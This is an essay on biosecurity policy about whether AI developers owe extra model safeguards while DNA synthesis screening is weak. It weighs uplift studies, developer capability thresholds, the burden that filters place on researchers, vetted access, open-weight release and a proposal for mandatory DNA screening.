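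This result depends on each contributor caring enough about the shared good, so it does not guarantee that DNA suppliers will screen well without being required to. Varian shows that in the weakest-link case reliability depends on whoever has the lowest benefit relative to cost, and that it declines as more parties with differing costs join. One new supplier with thin margins and little concern about biological attacks can undo the protection that the others' screening provides. Suppliers have a further reason to screen less carefully if they expect AI developers to be strict enough for everyone.

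How much the weakest link matters depends on how readily attackers switch to it. Most of the evidence comes from aviation. The economist Todd Sandler told NSF, the American science-funding agency, that after airports installed metal detectors, hijackings fell but hostage-taking rose in places with less protection. *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993) used quarterly data from 1968 to 1988 and found strong evidence that terrorists substitute some kinds of attack for others, but also that some kinds rise and fall together. A meta-analysis summarised by CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site, found about 6.8 more non-hijacking events per unit of time after airport security increased. Four of its five studies used data from the same years, 1968 to 1988, so they provide less independent evidence than four studies of different periods would.

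Researchers who study crime prevention are less pessimistic. Hsu and Apel (2015) write in *A Situational Model of Displacement and Diffusion* that displacement is "far from inevitable" and that the benefits of prevention often spread to places it did not target. But displacement between suppliers is probably easier than these studies suggest, because switching DNA firms only means ordering the same thing from a different website, whereas moving from hijacking planes to taking hostages means changing the whole plan.

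### When rivals do not invest

Even for a firm that wants to protect itself, screening may not be worth the money unless its rivals screen too. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2003) models this with two airlines. Each can screen the bags it checks in, at a cost of 185 per trip. An airline that does not screen has a 0.2 chance of loading a bomb that destroys its own plane, a loss of 1,000. Neither airline rechecks transferred bags, so if one does not screen, the other has a 0.1 chance of losing a plane to a bag transferred from it.

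If the other airline screens, screening is worth buying because it saves an expected 200 and costs 185. If the other airline does not screen, the expected saving falls to 180, less than the cost, because a tenth of the time a transferred bag would have destroyed the plane anyway. The airlines can therefore settle into both screening, at a cost of 185 each, or neither screening, with an expected loss of 280 each. Both would prefer the safer outcome, but neither gains by screening alone.

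The problem can get much worse as the number of parties grows. On a computer network, one infected machine can infect all the others. Under Kunreuther and Heal's network formula, with the airline figures and nine unprotected neighbours, protecting a machine is worth only about 77, and the value approaches zero as the network grows.

DNA firms could be in a similar position if a government responded to an attack by shutting down the whole trade. A careful firm would suffer for a careless rival's sale, so its own screening would protect it less. The comparison is imperfect because Kunreuther and Heal assume the chances of a bomb are fixed. A DNA firm that screens may send attackers to its rival, which would raise the chance that the rival's mistake hurts them both.

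Another difference, probably a more important one, is that the airline loses its own plane, while most of the harm from a biological attack would fall on the public. Suppose the firm with twelve staff is worth $1 million, and selling without checks gives it a one in 10,000 chance each year of supplying an attack that would ruin it. Its own expected loss is $100 a year, compared with $80,000 for screening. The firm would not screen even if every rival did, so a promise by all suppliers to act together would not be enough. If the attack caused $100 billion in losses to society, society's expected loss would be $10 million a year. Harm to outsiders strengthens the case for enforced rules, as Kunreuther and Heal note with the example of building codes.

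*Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) reported that leading suppliers who already screened voluntarily were calling for a regulatory baseline. This fits the model, in which each firm's screening is worth more when the others screen. The leaders may also simply have wanted a rule that made competitors bear a cost they themselves were already paying.

### The missing numbers

Nobody knows the real value of d1. Testers can measure how much effort it takes to get past a model's safeguards, and *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a hypothetical developer could use that figure to estimate how many people the safeguards would dissuade. But the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) warns that rapid change in AI makes it hard to test safeguards under realistic conditions or collect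 systematic data on how well they work. For d2, tests can show how often software flags a dangerous sequence, which is not the same as how often a determined customer gives up.

The value of a is even harder to find, because it depends on which tools future attackers would choose and what they could do without them. The extent to which the two controls fail together is unknown for the same reason. Companies may know what they spend on filters and screening software, but nobody keeps a single record of the research that honest scientists delay or abandon because of these controls.

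Finally, the value of a control depends on the number of attempts. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from five quantities, including how many people would try and how many the authorities or other defences would stop. Its baseline estimate is 0.15% (90% range 0.02% to 1.4%), and its estimate for a scenario with much more capable AI is 1.0% (range 0.15% to 13%). The top of the baseline range is 70 times the bottom. Choosing a target requires an estimate like this, but dividing the work to meet a given target does not.

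## Whether AI developers should make up for weak downstream controls

AI developers can only partly make up for poor DNA screening, because attackers can avoid models that have safeguards. Whether developers have a duty to do what they can is a moral question, and the argument for that duty has four premises.

1. AI models add to the danger of a catastrophic attack.
2. Downstream controls are weak now.
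3. AI developers can reduce the danger at an acceptable cost.
4. Nobody else will act in time.
5. Therefore, AI developers owe compensating safeguards until the others do act.

The argument also assumes that someone who adds to a danger and can reduce it at acceptable cost should do so if nobody else will. This principle combines the tests of causal contribution, control and cost, and it is hard to reject outright. Most of the disagreement is about the argument's other premises.

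The conclusion is about the extra safeguards needed when DNA firms screen poorly. A developer whose model helps attackers probably owes some protection even if every firm screens well. In the earlier cost example, weak screening raised developers' costs from $6 million to $46 million, and the argument is about whether they owe the extra $40 million.

The second premise is the least disputed, because the 2026 screening policy covers only federally funded researchers and an attacker needs only one careless supplier. The other three premises need more testing.

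### How much models help beginners

Early evidence on the first premise was mixed. Chan and colleagues describe a classroom exercise at MIT in which chatbots took less than an hour to name candidate pandemic pathogens and suggest ways to acquire them. OpenAI tested 100 people and found that GPT-4 gave at most a mild advantage over the internet, too small to be statistically significant. RAND found no significant difference between attack plans written with and without AI. By early 2025, though, OpenAI's model o3 was outperforming 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models.

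A high exam score doesn't mean a beginner using the model could do the laboratory work. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which describes a small pilot study with people who had never worked in a biology laboratory, calls this practical help "real uplift" to distinguish it from uplift in knowledge.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public test of real uplift, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the relevant techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked independently on five tasks that modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence,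 using a virus common in gene therapy. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The participants had no written protocols and had to work out which materials to use. The AI models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that detect and block dangerous requests, so the trial measured what the models could add without that protection.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). These are too few successes to show that AI makes no difference. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the trial team's own summary, notes that one or two lucky participants could swing the result. The team had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rate they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds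 of success.

The partial results slightly favour the AI group. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group did so about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also split four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group reached each step but one. After seeing how few people had finished, they pooled the data from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. So the models may have lowered people's chances somewhat or more than doubled them, but a larger effect is unlikely for those models and users.

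Hong and colleagues supplied the materials and the laboratory, so their trial did not test whether AI helps someone get past a DNA supplier or whether a beginner could set up a laboratory. They warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

### Why the models failed to help more

How much newer models would help depends partly on why the AI group did poorly. A more knowledgeable model would help only a little if the participants mainly lacked manual skill, but better models might help a lot if the problem was bad advice from the models.

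*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026), by a group from RAND and the nonprofit SecureBio, examined participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks. It concentrated on the DNA-assembly task, which began with choosing the right pieces of DNA from a list, a step people could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials as having chosen correctly. Only 12 went on to succeed at the task, which suggested that most had failed during the lab work.

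But many of the 56 had asked for several pieces, only some of which were right. When Rodriguez and colleagues checked what people used in their last attempt, 27 had the wrong pieces and four more had the wrong method. That left 29 who could have succeeded, so the success rate at the bench was as high as 41% (12 of 29), not the original 21% (12 of 56). They also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and that the older models did much worse on badly written questions.

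This makes it harder to treat the trial as proof that laboratory skill will keep beginners out, but it doesn't prove the opposite. The 29 people who planned correctly were probably more able than the others, so giving everyone a correct plan might not produce a 41% success rate. And 17 of the 29 still failed with a plan that should have worked.

### Larger gains on a computer

AI appears to help much more with work done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared beginners using AI models with beginners using only the internet on eight sets of biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. The AI users were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Scores from experts working without AI were available for four of the sets, and the beginners with AI outscored the experts on three.

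The ratio makes the gain sound bigger than it was. A blog post, *Novice Uplift?*, points out that accuracy rose from about 5% to 17%, so the AI users still got most answers wrong. The study was also small. Ten people from non-scientific backgrounds did the written problems, alternating between using AI and not using it. Another 47 people with scientific training did the programming tasks, usually one each. Most of the people doing written tasks were staff on hourly pay with no bonus for good answers. Zhang and colleagues mention this as a reason nobody would have cheated, but it may also have led some not to try very hard without AI.

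On SecureBio's virology test, experts averaged 22%, beginners with AI scored 28%, and recent models alone scored between 55% and 61%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. The comparison mixes model generations, but Zhang and colleagues also found that models alone often did better than the people using them. Beginners were evidently not getting the best out of the models. AI could therefore help them more as they learn to use it, even if the models stayed the same.

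The laboratory trial and the computer study are compatible because they tested different steps of the pathway. Both mostly used models from mid-2025. Rodriguez and colleagues think a new laboratory trial might find more uplift, but nobody seems to have published one with 2026 models. There is also little evidence about people with some training. Chan and colleagues suggest that someone with basic university biology might gain more than a complete beginner, because they can ask better questions and notice wrong answers. If so, the trials may have missed the group that matters most.

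The first premise is probably true in that models add something to the danger, but how much they add is unknown. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that several companies added safeguards to models in 2025 after tests could not rule out meaningful help to beginners. These companies therefore acted on the weaker premise that models might add to the danger. This is reasonable when the possible harm is an epidemic, but it makes the third premise more important, because safeguards against a danger that might be small have to impose a reasonably low burden.

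### What developers do at their thresholds

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model at CB-1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model at CB-2 could functionally replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, its safety testing report, places their underlying model at CB-1 but below CB-2, with some uncertainty.

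Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, which has additional filters on biology, while Anthropic gives direct access to Mythos 5.1 only to people and organisations it has vetted. Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released on 22 September 2026, also counts as CB-1. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, it still had several of the weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2, and it has the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable.

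OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out when the company requires safeguards, makes a similar distinction. Under the April 2025 version, a model has High capability if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. Critical capability involves help with dangerous new threats. Hindustan Times reported that OpenAI, like Anthropic and Google, tightened its precautions in 2025 because it could no longer rule out that its models would help people with little scientific background.

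These thresholds depend on the model's capabilities, so a company that followed them strictly would apply the same safeguards whether DNA suppliers screened every order or none. In that sense, current safeguards do not compensate for weak screening, although a company may privately take screening into account.

The thresholds also leave a lot to judgement. In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger Zvi noticed that Opus 5, an earlier model, looked slightly better than Mythos 5 on virology but had lighter biology filters than Fable. He asked why Fable needed the stricter filters if Opus 5 did not. Anthropic said this was because Opus 5 had other weaknesses, such as poor judgement about the scope of a task. Opus 5.5 then received the stricter filters.

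### What safeguards cost honest researchers

Attackers are rare, so even an accurate filter mostly blocks honest people. Suppose ten in a million biology conversations come from would-be attackers, and a filter catches nine of them but wrongly blocks 1% of the honest ones. It would block about 10,000 honest conversations to catch nine dangerous ones. The real numbers are unknown, but the ratio will be poor for any crime this uncommon.

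*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the number of biology requests blocked by Fable 5 by about 85%. The aim was to reduce false alarms, and the filters still blocked research in fields such as virology and toxicology that could be used for both good and harm. In the invented example, an 85% cut in wrongful blocks would leave about 1,500 honest conversations blocked instead of 10,000.

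This is encouraging for the third premise if the looser filter catches as many attackers as the old one, because most of the original burden would then have added no safety. If it catches fewer, Anthropic has moved some of the risk back to the public. Outsiders cannot easily tell which is true, because that would require testing both versions on the same dangerous requests. The virologists who are still blocked are also the researchers whose work matters most for vaccines against dangerous pathogens. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026), which summarizes New York Times reporting, notes that some scientists fear tighter limits on AI's biological abilities would hold back drug discovery.

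### Vetted access

The usual reply to the objection that safeguards hinder legitimate users is vetted access, in which a developer checks who a user is and gives approved users a less restricted model. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026), organisations can apply to Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program if the Opus 5.5 safeguards impede their biological research. Mythos 5.1 is available on similar terms.

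In principle, vetting users is much better than applying a single filter to everyone. A filter has little information about who is asking, and the same request about a virus may be routine from a vaccine laboratory and worrying from an anonymous account. Vetting lets the developer make up for weak downstream controls by keeping a strict filter for strangers, without blocking most professional work.

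But vetting burdens some applicants more than others. A large university can fill in an application and name a responsible official. A student, a new company or a laboratory in a country whose institutions the developer doesn't know may find this harder, even if their work is just as legitimate. Researchers also have to apply separately to each developer unless the companies recognise each other's decisions.

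Vetting also does little about insiders. A check of employers and qualifications might well have approved the scientists whose chikungunya request Anthropic blocked. A developer that only checks credentials would give its least restricted model to the people with the most skill. Vetting therefore has to cover the project as well as the person, and the developer still has to monitor approved users. An attacker could also use a compromised account at an approved institution to bypass the filters.

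### Whether the safeguards work

The third premise also requires that safeguards reduce the danger, and the evidence for this is mixed. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting information with possible harmful uses, despite the models' safeguards. These were self-reports, and much of the information was probably ordinary science. Still, safeguards that gave so few participants difficulty are unlikely to have stopped many of them.

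David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who tested a chatbot for an AI company, said it volunteered steps towards an attack that he had not asked about, and he considered the safeguards the company then added insufficient. One expert compared current protections to a "flimsy wooden fence", SFist reports. Companies including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the answers contained public information and did not enable real-world harm. That may be true of any single answer, but by their own account the companies added safeguards because they could not rule out that their models would give an attacker real help, so they cannot rely on this reply for every model.

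Developers still have reason to act, because even a filter that stops only careless attackers reduces the number who reach a DNA supplier. But the points above suggest that trying to make up for weak suppliers may achieve less than spending the same money on screening, and that a developer that claims its safeguards do this should publish some evidence.

### Specialised biological tools

The argument for compensation is much weaker for makers of specialised biological tools. Chan and colleagues report that one analysis counted 1,107 AI-enabled tools in 76 countries, and that almost as many appeared in 2023 and 2024 as in the four years before. The analysts assessed 57 leading tools in detail and found that 82.5% had at least one open component. Of the tools they classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open. The more dangerous tools were no harder to obtain than the others, and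 Stewart's figure suggests that very few had safeguards.

The cost of safeguards looks very different for a university group. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (Moulange, Alexanian and colleagues, 2023) estimated that training RoseTTAFold, a popular tool for predicting protein structures, would cost about $10,000, compared with a reported $63 million for GPT-4. A rule that applies only above a computing-power threshold would miss most biological design tools. Their developers are also spread across many countries and often have no security staff.

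In *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools*, a paper for the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, Rivera (2025) concludes that vetted access would cost too much for the academic groups that usually build the tools. Developers also do not know which threats to guard against, because no agency has told them. Rivera thinks vetted access is probably the wrong approach for present tools, though more powerful ones may soon justify it. American national laboratories could reduce the cost by hosting the riskier models, so that university groups could share their work without running a secure service.

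Many developers of protein-design tools reject the first premise as it applies to them. Rivera reports that several argued at a January 2025 workshop that a design on a computer is not a hazard until someone makes it, and that finding a design that works still takes a lot of laboratory testing. Rivera accepts this but expects better tools to need less testing, and points out that it is better to catch a threat at the design stage than after someone has made it.

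Leaving dangerous data out of training offers some protection without the cost of running a service. The makers of Evo 2 excluded the genomes of viruses known to infect humans. Chan and colleagues write that other researchers later trained the model further on data from such viruses and recovered a modest part of the missing ability. Anyone who has the parameters can attempt the same, so exclusion makes misuse harder but doesn't prevent it.

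For these tools, DNA suppliers mostly have to make up for what tool makers cannot do. This is also difficult, because traditional screening looks for similarity to known dangerous sequences, and AI tools can produce sequences that differ from them. Rivera wants the government to fund screening standards for AI-generated sequences, but says that screening is one of the last checkpoints and should not be the only one. Tool makers still have one decision that only they can make, which is whether to publish a tool's parameters.

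### Whether nobody else will act in time

The fourth premise is a prediction about governments and suppliers. In its favour, SFist reports that the Trump administration has scaled back some biosecurity oversight and funding and left key federal posts unfilled. American rules also still have gaps, about twenty years after suppliers first had screening software. A developer can decide on its own to tighten its filters.

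However, the government did act in November 2026, and Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks* lists a report in Science that biosecurity experts gave the new rules "tempered praise". The premise that nobody else will act is therefore too strong. A more defensible premise is that others will act slowly and leave gaps, and that an attack could happen in the meantime. This supports a temporary duty, but not a permanent one.

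AI developers who make up for weak downstream controls may help keep those controls weak. If they announce that their filters have biological misuse under control, legislators have less reason to spend time on DNA screening, and suppliers have less reason to accept its cost.

It is hard to know how large this effect is. Companies strengthened their safeguards in 2025 and the new screening policy followed in 2026, so compensation did not prevent action in that case. But nobody knows whether a stronger law would have come sooner without it. The effect probably depends on what developers say about their safeguards. A company that describes its filters as a stopgap, and publishes how much they hinder honest researchers, gives legislators a reason to act. In the invented cost example, better screening would save developers $40 million, a strong motive to lobby for it.

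If AI developers refused to make up for weak downstream controls in order to keep pressure on legislators, the result would be worse than if they compensated. The public would be exposed to the danger while legislators decided what to do, and it never agreed to bear that risk.

### Developers who escape the duty

A company that hosts its model can add filters when DNA suppliers are careless and remove them when suppliers improve. A company that has released its model's weights can do neither, so a duty that applied only to companies that still control their models would fall on the careful ones. Some developers might release their models openly to avoid the expense.

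As with the control test, the duty should apply at the time of release. A developer deciding whether to publish a model's parameters should estimate how much uplift the model would give without its safeguards, and how good DNA screening is likely to be for as long as people use the model. The second estimate should be pessimistic, because the developer cannot correct it after release. A model might therefore be safe to host for now, with strict filters making up for suppliers' weak screening, but unsafe to publish.

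This rule would greatly reduce openness. Open models let scientists check and build on each other's work, and closing them concentrates power in the few companies that can afford to host them. The rule should therefore apply only to models that add substantially to the danger, and the evidence so far doesn't show that most biological tools do. The rule also wouldn't bind developers in countries that don't adopt it.

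### When rivals do not follow

A company may also question the cost of strict safeguards if an attacker can use a competitor's model instead. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but most such measures remain voluntary, and a few jurisdictions are just beginning to make some of them law.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework allows the company to adjust its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another leading developer has released a model with High or Critical capability without comparable protection. OpenAI must first judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

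Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect in February 2026. Semafor reported that month that the company had dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. Unlike OpenAI's clause, which concerns how strictly to guard models, this change concerns whether to keep building them, so a company could keep every biology filter in place and still decline to pause. Both provisions make a company's actions depend on what its rivals do.

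The reasoning behind both provisions resembles that of the two careless DNA firms. If a rival already offers the same help without protection, one company's filters prevent less harm but hinder honest researchers just as much. But if every company reasons this way, they all end up with weak safeguards, and each can cite the others as justification.

OpenAI's last condition would prevent that if every developer adopted it. A company that relaxes its safeguards must remain more protective than the rival it is responding to, so the rival, already less strict, could not use the change as a reason to relax further. Safeguards could then fall only towards the level of a developer that had not accepted the condition. But "more protective" is hard to measure, since one company may have better filters and another better checks on its customers, and the company that wants to relax its safeguards makes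 the comparison itself.

OpenAI's clause lets the company respond to weaker safeguards at another AI developer, but it lacks a similar provision for stronger or weaker screening at DNA suppliers, which a duty to compensate would require.

### A condition for relaxing the duty

The word "until" in the conclusion means little unless somebody specifies when the others have done enough. Otherwise, a developer could drop its extra safeguards as soon as a new law is announced, or keep them for years after they stop being worthwhile.

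A workable condition would depend on how well screening performs. The invented cost figures show how a sliding scale might work under the same assumptions as before, including the target of letting only 4% of attempts through.

| Share that DNA screening stops | Share that developers must stop | Developers' cost |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 92% | $46 million |
| 75% | 84% | $21 million |
| 80% | 80% | $16 million |
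| 90% | 60% | $6 million |

Most of the gain comes early, as screening improves from 50% to 75%. Developers could therefore loosen their filters before suppliers' screening is nearly perfect, and researchers would benefit somewhat from each improvement.

Developers should judge downstream controls by the least careful supplier that an ordinary customer can use, because attackers can look for that supplier. Independent testers could place harmless orders that should raise an alarm and record which firms refuse them. A developer might then promise to move one row down the table once every supplier has met the higher standard for a year, and to move back up if any supplier falls below it. The promise should leave some margin for error, because test orders measure only what firms flag.

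Somebody other than the developer should decide whether suppliers have met the standard, since the developer saves money if they have. Companies already set the thresholds at which the duty would start. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists a revised threshold for new biological and chemical weapons among recent changes to the company's own policy. Such a revision may be sensible, but a company can easily escape a duty if it decides both when the duty starts and when it ends.

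The condition would also have to change as models become more capable. Screening works best against known pathogens, the concern at CB-1, because suppliers can look for their sequences. At CB-2 the concern is new weapons, which might contain no sequence on any supplier's list. If a model reached that level, suppliers' good record of refusing test orders based on known pathogens would no longer be enough reason for the developer to relax its safeguards.

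## Whether the main duty belongs to DNA suppliers, and who pays

If AI developers relax their filters as DNA screening improves, the firms that make DNA will have to do more of the work of preventing misuse. Some writers on biosecurity think these firms should already carry the main duty, because they control the step that turns a design into physical material. Many suppliers agree that the law should require them to screen. It is less clear whether this arrangement asks too little of AI companies, and who should pay for the screening.

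### The case for the physical step

Dean Ball, who writes about technology policy, argued in a 2024 essay for his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, that AI is "precisely the wrong layer of the production chain to target". He reasoned that legitimate companies would obey a law on AI models, but someone planning an attack would not worry about a fine. To keep models away from attackers, a government would have to remove open models from the internet, along with the scientific data and free software that people use to train new ones. Ball thought this would take something like China's Great Firewall. He added that some useful biological models are cheap to train, and estimated that CodonBERT, a tool for designing mRNA, would cost about $1,000 to train on rented computers.

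DNA synthesis machines and laboratories are specialised physical equipment, so Ball thought a government could regulate them strictly without limiting what people may write, read or program. He compared a ban on substandard AI models to a ban on publishing unapproved textbooks, which is very different from deciding which textbooks public schools will buy. His list of controls included mandatory DNA screening, export rules for synthesis equipment, and identity checks at cloud labs and data centres.

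Part of this essay is out of date. Ball relied on the early RAND study that found no significant difference between attack plans written with and without AI, but AI companies have since said they cannot rule out that newer models help beginners. His point about enforcement holds up better, since many of the riskiest biological tools are open. It is an argument against trying to control every model, so a company that hosts its own model can still have a duty. But it does suggest that the company's refusals should not be the main protection.

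The fullest case for focusing on DNA suppliers is *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain*, a plan published in June 2026 by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. Staff of Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity projects, wrote it. They and their research partners compared more than 200 possible points of intervention, from pipettes to safety cabinets, and found none as promising as synthetic DNA. Almost every way of engineering a pandemic pathogen requires synthetic DNA, while many other supplies matter only for some pathogens. A DNA order is also far better evidence of a customer's purpose than the purchase of a petri dish. Long, accurate DNA is hard to make, so there are only about 200 suppliers of gene-length DNA worldwide, about 70% of them in the United States, China and the European Union.

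Sentinel Bio has an interest in this conclusion because it funds screening tools, but the reasoning is still persuasive, particularly about what an order reveals. As with a chatbot's filter, nearly all the orders that DNA suppliers flag will come from honest customers. But a supplier can hold an order for a few days while somebody contacts the customer's university, and then ship it, so the honest customer faces a delay and some paperwork. A chatbot's filter usually has to decide immediately, with little besides the conversation to go on.

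Most researchers would hardly notice DNA screening. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, which favours screening, points out that ordering DNA takes days and developing a drug takes years, so an occasional delayed order adds little to the total time. The burden is heavier for researchers who work on dangerous pathogens, whom AI filters also block most often. Hovde, Weathers and Franz (2026), in *Competitive Compliance*, interviewed scientists who complained that they could not tell which sequences a supplier would flag or which documents would satisfy it. A clear standard would remove some of that uncertainty.

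Screening also applies to everyone who orders DNA, whether they used a chatbot with safeguards, an open-weight model or a textbook. It is therefore safer to rely on than model safeguards while nobody knows how many attackers depend on models that have them. This matters especially for China, which according to ChinaTalk has about a third of the world's DNA suppliers and an AI industry that releases many open models.

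### How much screening is enough

One careless supplier can undo the work of the others if attackers can find it, which seems a serious problem for any plan that depends on suppliers. IFP replies that attackers often won't know which supplier is careless, and that the risk of an investigation will deter some of them. Its example is LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that let American police track stolen cars. Thieves could not tell which cars had one, and car theft fell sharply in cities that introduced it, although fewer than 2% of cars had one.

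Sentinel Bio's staff and the biotechnologist Rocco Casagrande modeled how a would-be attacker might try to order dangerous DNA. The attacker may give up before ordering, find a supplier that doesn't screen, get past one that does, or fail and try again unless the police intervene. In the model, adding a few more screening suppliers makes almost no difference when few suppliers screen, but the benefit rises quickly once more than 50–60% do. IFP proposes a target of more than 80% of suppliers screening by 2030, with 90% of suppliers correctly identifying sequences of concern in realistic tests.

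The comparison with car theft is weaker than it looks, because a professional thief steals many cars and will eventually steal one with LoJack, while an attacker needs only one successful order. The model also depends on attackers not knowing which suppliers screen, which is hard to reconcile with government policy. IFP warns against publishing a list of suppliers that screen, because it would also show attackers which ones to try instead. But the 2026 screening policy requires federally funded researchers to buy from certified suppliers, so they need some way to find out which suppliers are certified. A law covering every supplier would largely solve this, since attackers could then learn little from a list.

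ChinaTalk reports that firms with roughly 80% of the world's synthesis capacity screen voluntarily, and Hovde and colleagues cite an estimate that 20% of orders go unscreened. These figures don't show that IFP's target has been met, because the target concerns the share of companies. If the 40 largest of 200 suppliers had 80% of the capacity and were the only ones to screen, coverage would be 80% by capacity but 20% by company. An attacker looking for a supplier would care more about the share of companies that screen.

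Screening has limits even where suppliers do it. Testers have repeatedly found gaps, some of which screening companies then repaired, and some routes to a dangerous pathogen do not involve ordering DNA. IFP, one of the strongest advocates of screening, also wants controls on biological AI models, pathogen collections and laboratories for hire. Giving suppliers the main duty would still leave duties for others.

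### What the open letter asks for

On 3 June 2026, scientists, technologists, security experts and former White House officials published an open letter to American legislators, which IFP and the Foundation for American Innovation had organised. The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists, and top tech leaders want Congress* lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI among the AI signatories.

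GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) reprints the text, in which the signatories ask Congress to make screening mandatory for orders of synthetic DNA and RNA and for the machines that make them. Suppliers would check each request for sequences of concern and verify the customer before shipping. They would also record orders and sequences so that investigators could trace a threat that the first check missed. The signatories argue that knowing about these records would itself deter misuse. They ask Congress to act in its current session and suggest that states consider rules based on existing federal and industry guidelines.

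The letter makes no demands of AI companies. It contains no commitment to safeguards, no offer of money and no promise to warn suppliers about suspicious users, though a letter about one policy need not cover others. Its signatories call the evidence about present threats "genuinely mixed" and say that support for screening does not depend on any particular view of AI, which helps explain how people who disagree about AI could all sign it.

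One signatory, Christine Wormuth, who heads the Nuclear Threat Initiative, wrote the next day that screening should be part of a layered defence that includes managed access, or limits on who can use powerful tools. She supports the letter partly because it builds on what responsible companies already do. But the letter does not include her point about layered defence, so Congress could do everything it asks without requiring anything from AI companies.

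### Whether AI companies are passing on the burden

One objection is that AI companies would gain from a law whose costs fall on others, even though their own progress is the signatories' main reason for urgency. The signatories say that AI may erode the knowledge barriers that have kept biological weapons out of most people's hands. The American DNA synthesis industry is small next to AI, with a market worth $1.60 billion in 2024, according to Hovde and colleagues. In the invented cost example, better screening let developers cut their spending on safeguards by $40 million, so they have a financial reason to support it.

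Supporters of screening openly acknowledge this division of costs. ChinaTalk recommends screening as a topic for US-China talks partly because it would interfere little with AI development, as "the burden falls primarily on synthesis providers rather than model developers". According to the article, AI safeguards can also lead companies such as Anthropic to take blunt measures, like sending users to weaker models, which made the article more annoying to research. An AI company whose customers feel the same has a commercial reason to want someone else to do the checking.

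The objection is weaker because many DNA suppliers are asking for the same law. The chief executive of one supplier also signed the letter, and ChinaTalk lists Twist Bioscience, IDT and Ginkgo Bioworks among the supporters of a Senate bill that would require screening. Nor is the proposal wrong just because AI companies would benefit from it. The reasons for giving suppliers the job are that they have the sequence and the customer's address, which is true whoever lobbied for the rule.

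AI companies could also reply that they have not withdrawn their own safeguards in exchange. The record since June is mixed, as Anthropic loosened the biology filters on one model in August and gave another model stricter ones in September. Neither change depended on what DNA suppliers were doing.

This reply addresses the charge that AI companies are abandoning their own duties, but not the complaint about money. If AI makes screening more urgent and more difficult, it is reasonable to ask AI developers to pay part of the cost, even if suppliers do all the work.

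### Why cheaper DNA is harder to check

Over the decade before 2019, the price of making one pair of DNA letters fell from about a dollar to less than ten cents, according to the KBIA public-radio report *As Made-To-Order DNA Gets Cheaper, Keeping It Out Of The Wrong Hands*. Manufacturers had adapted inkjet printing to put many short pieces of DNA on a glass slide at once. Machines do most of the work, so a supplier can make far more DNA without hiring many more people.

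Software can compare an ordered sequence with a database cheaply, and some of this software is free. Reviewing a flagged order costs more, because somebody with scientific training has to decide whether the match matters and find out who the customer is and whether they have a good reason to want the sequence. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins told KBIA that such an order "sucks up the time and energy of a highly-paid employee". The review takes about as long for a gene that sells for $100 as for one that sells for $1,000.

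Epstein and colleagues describe a code of conduct that a German industry group was drafting in 2008 and 2009, under which human experts would examine the closest match for each order. This was expensive, and falling prices left little margin to pay for it. In July 2009 two of the largest manufacturers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed replacing the human analysis with an automatic check against a predefined list that they would keep updating. The automatic check was faster and cheaper but less comprehensive. Critics said it was worse than what many firms were already doing, and the two companies withdrew the plan by September.

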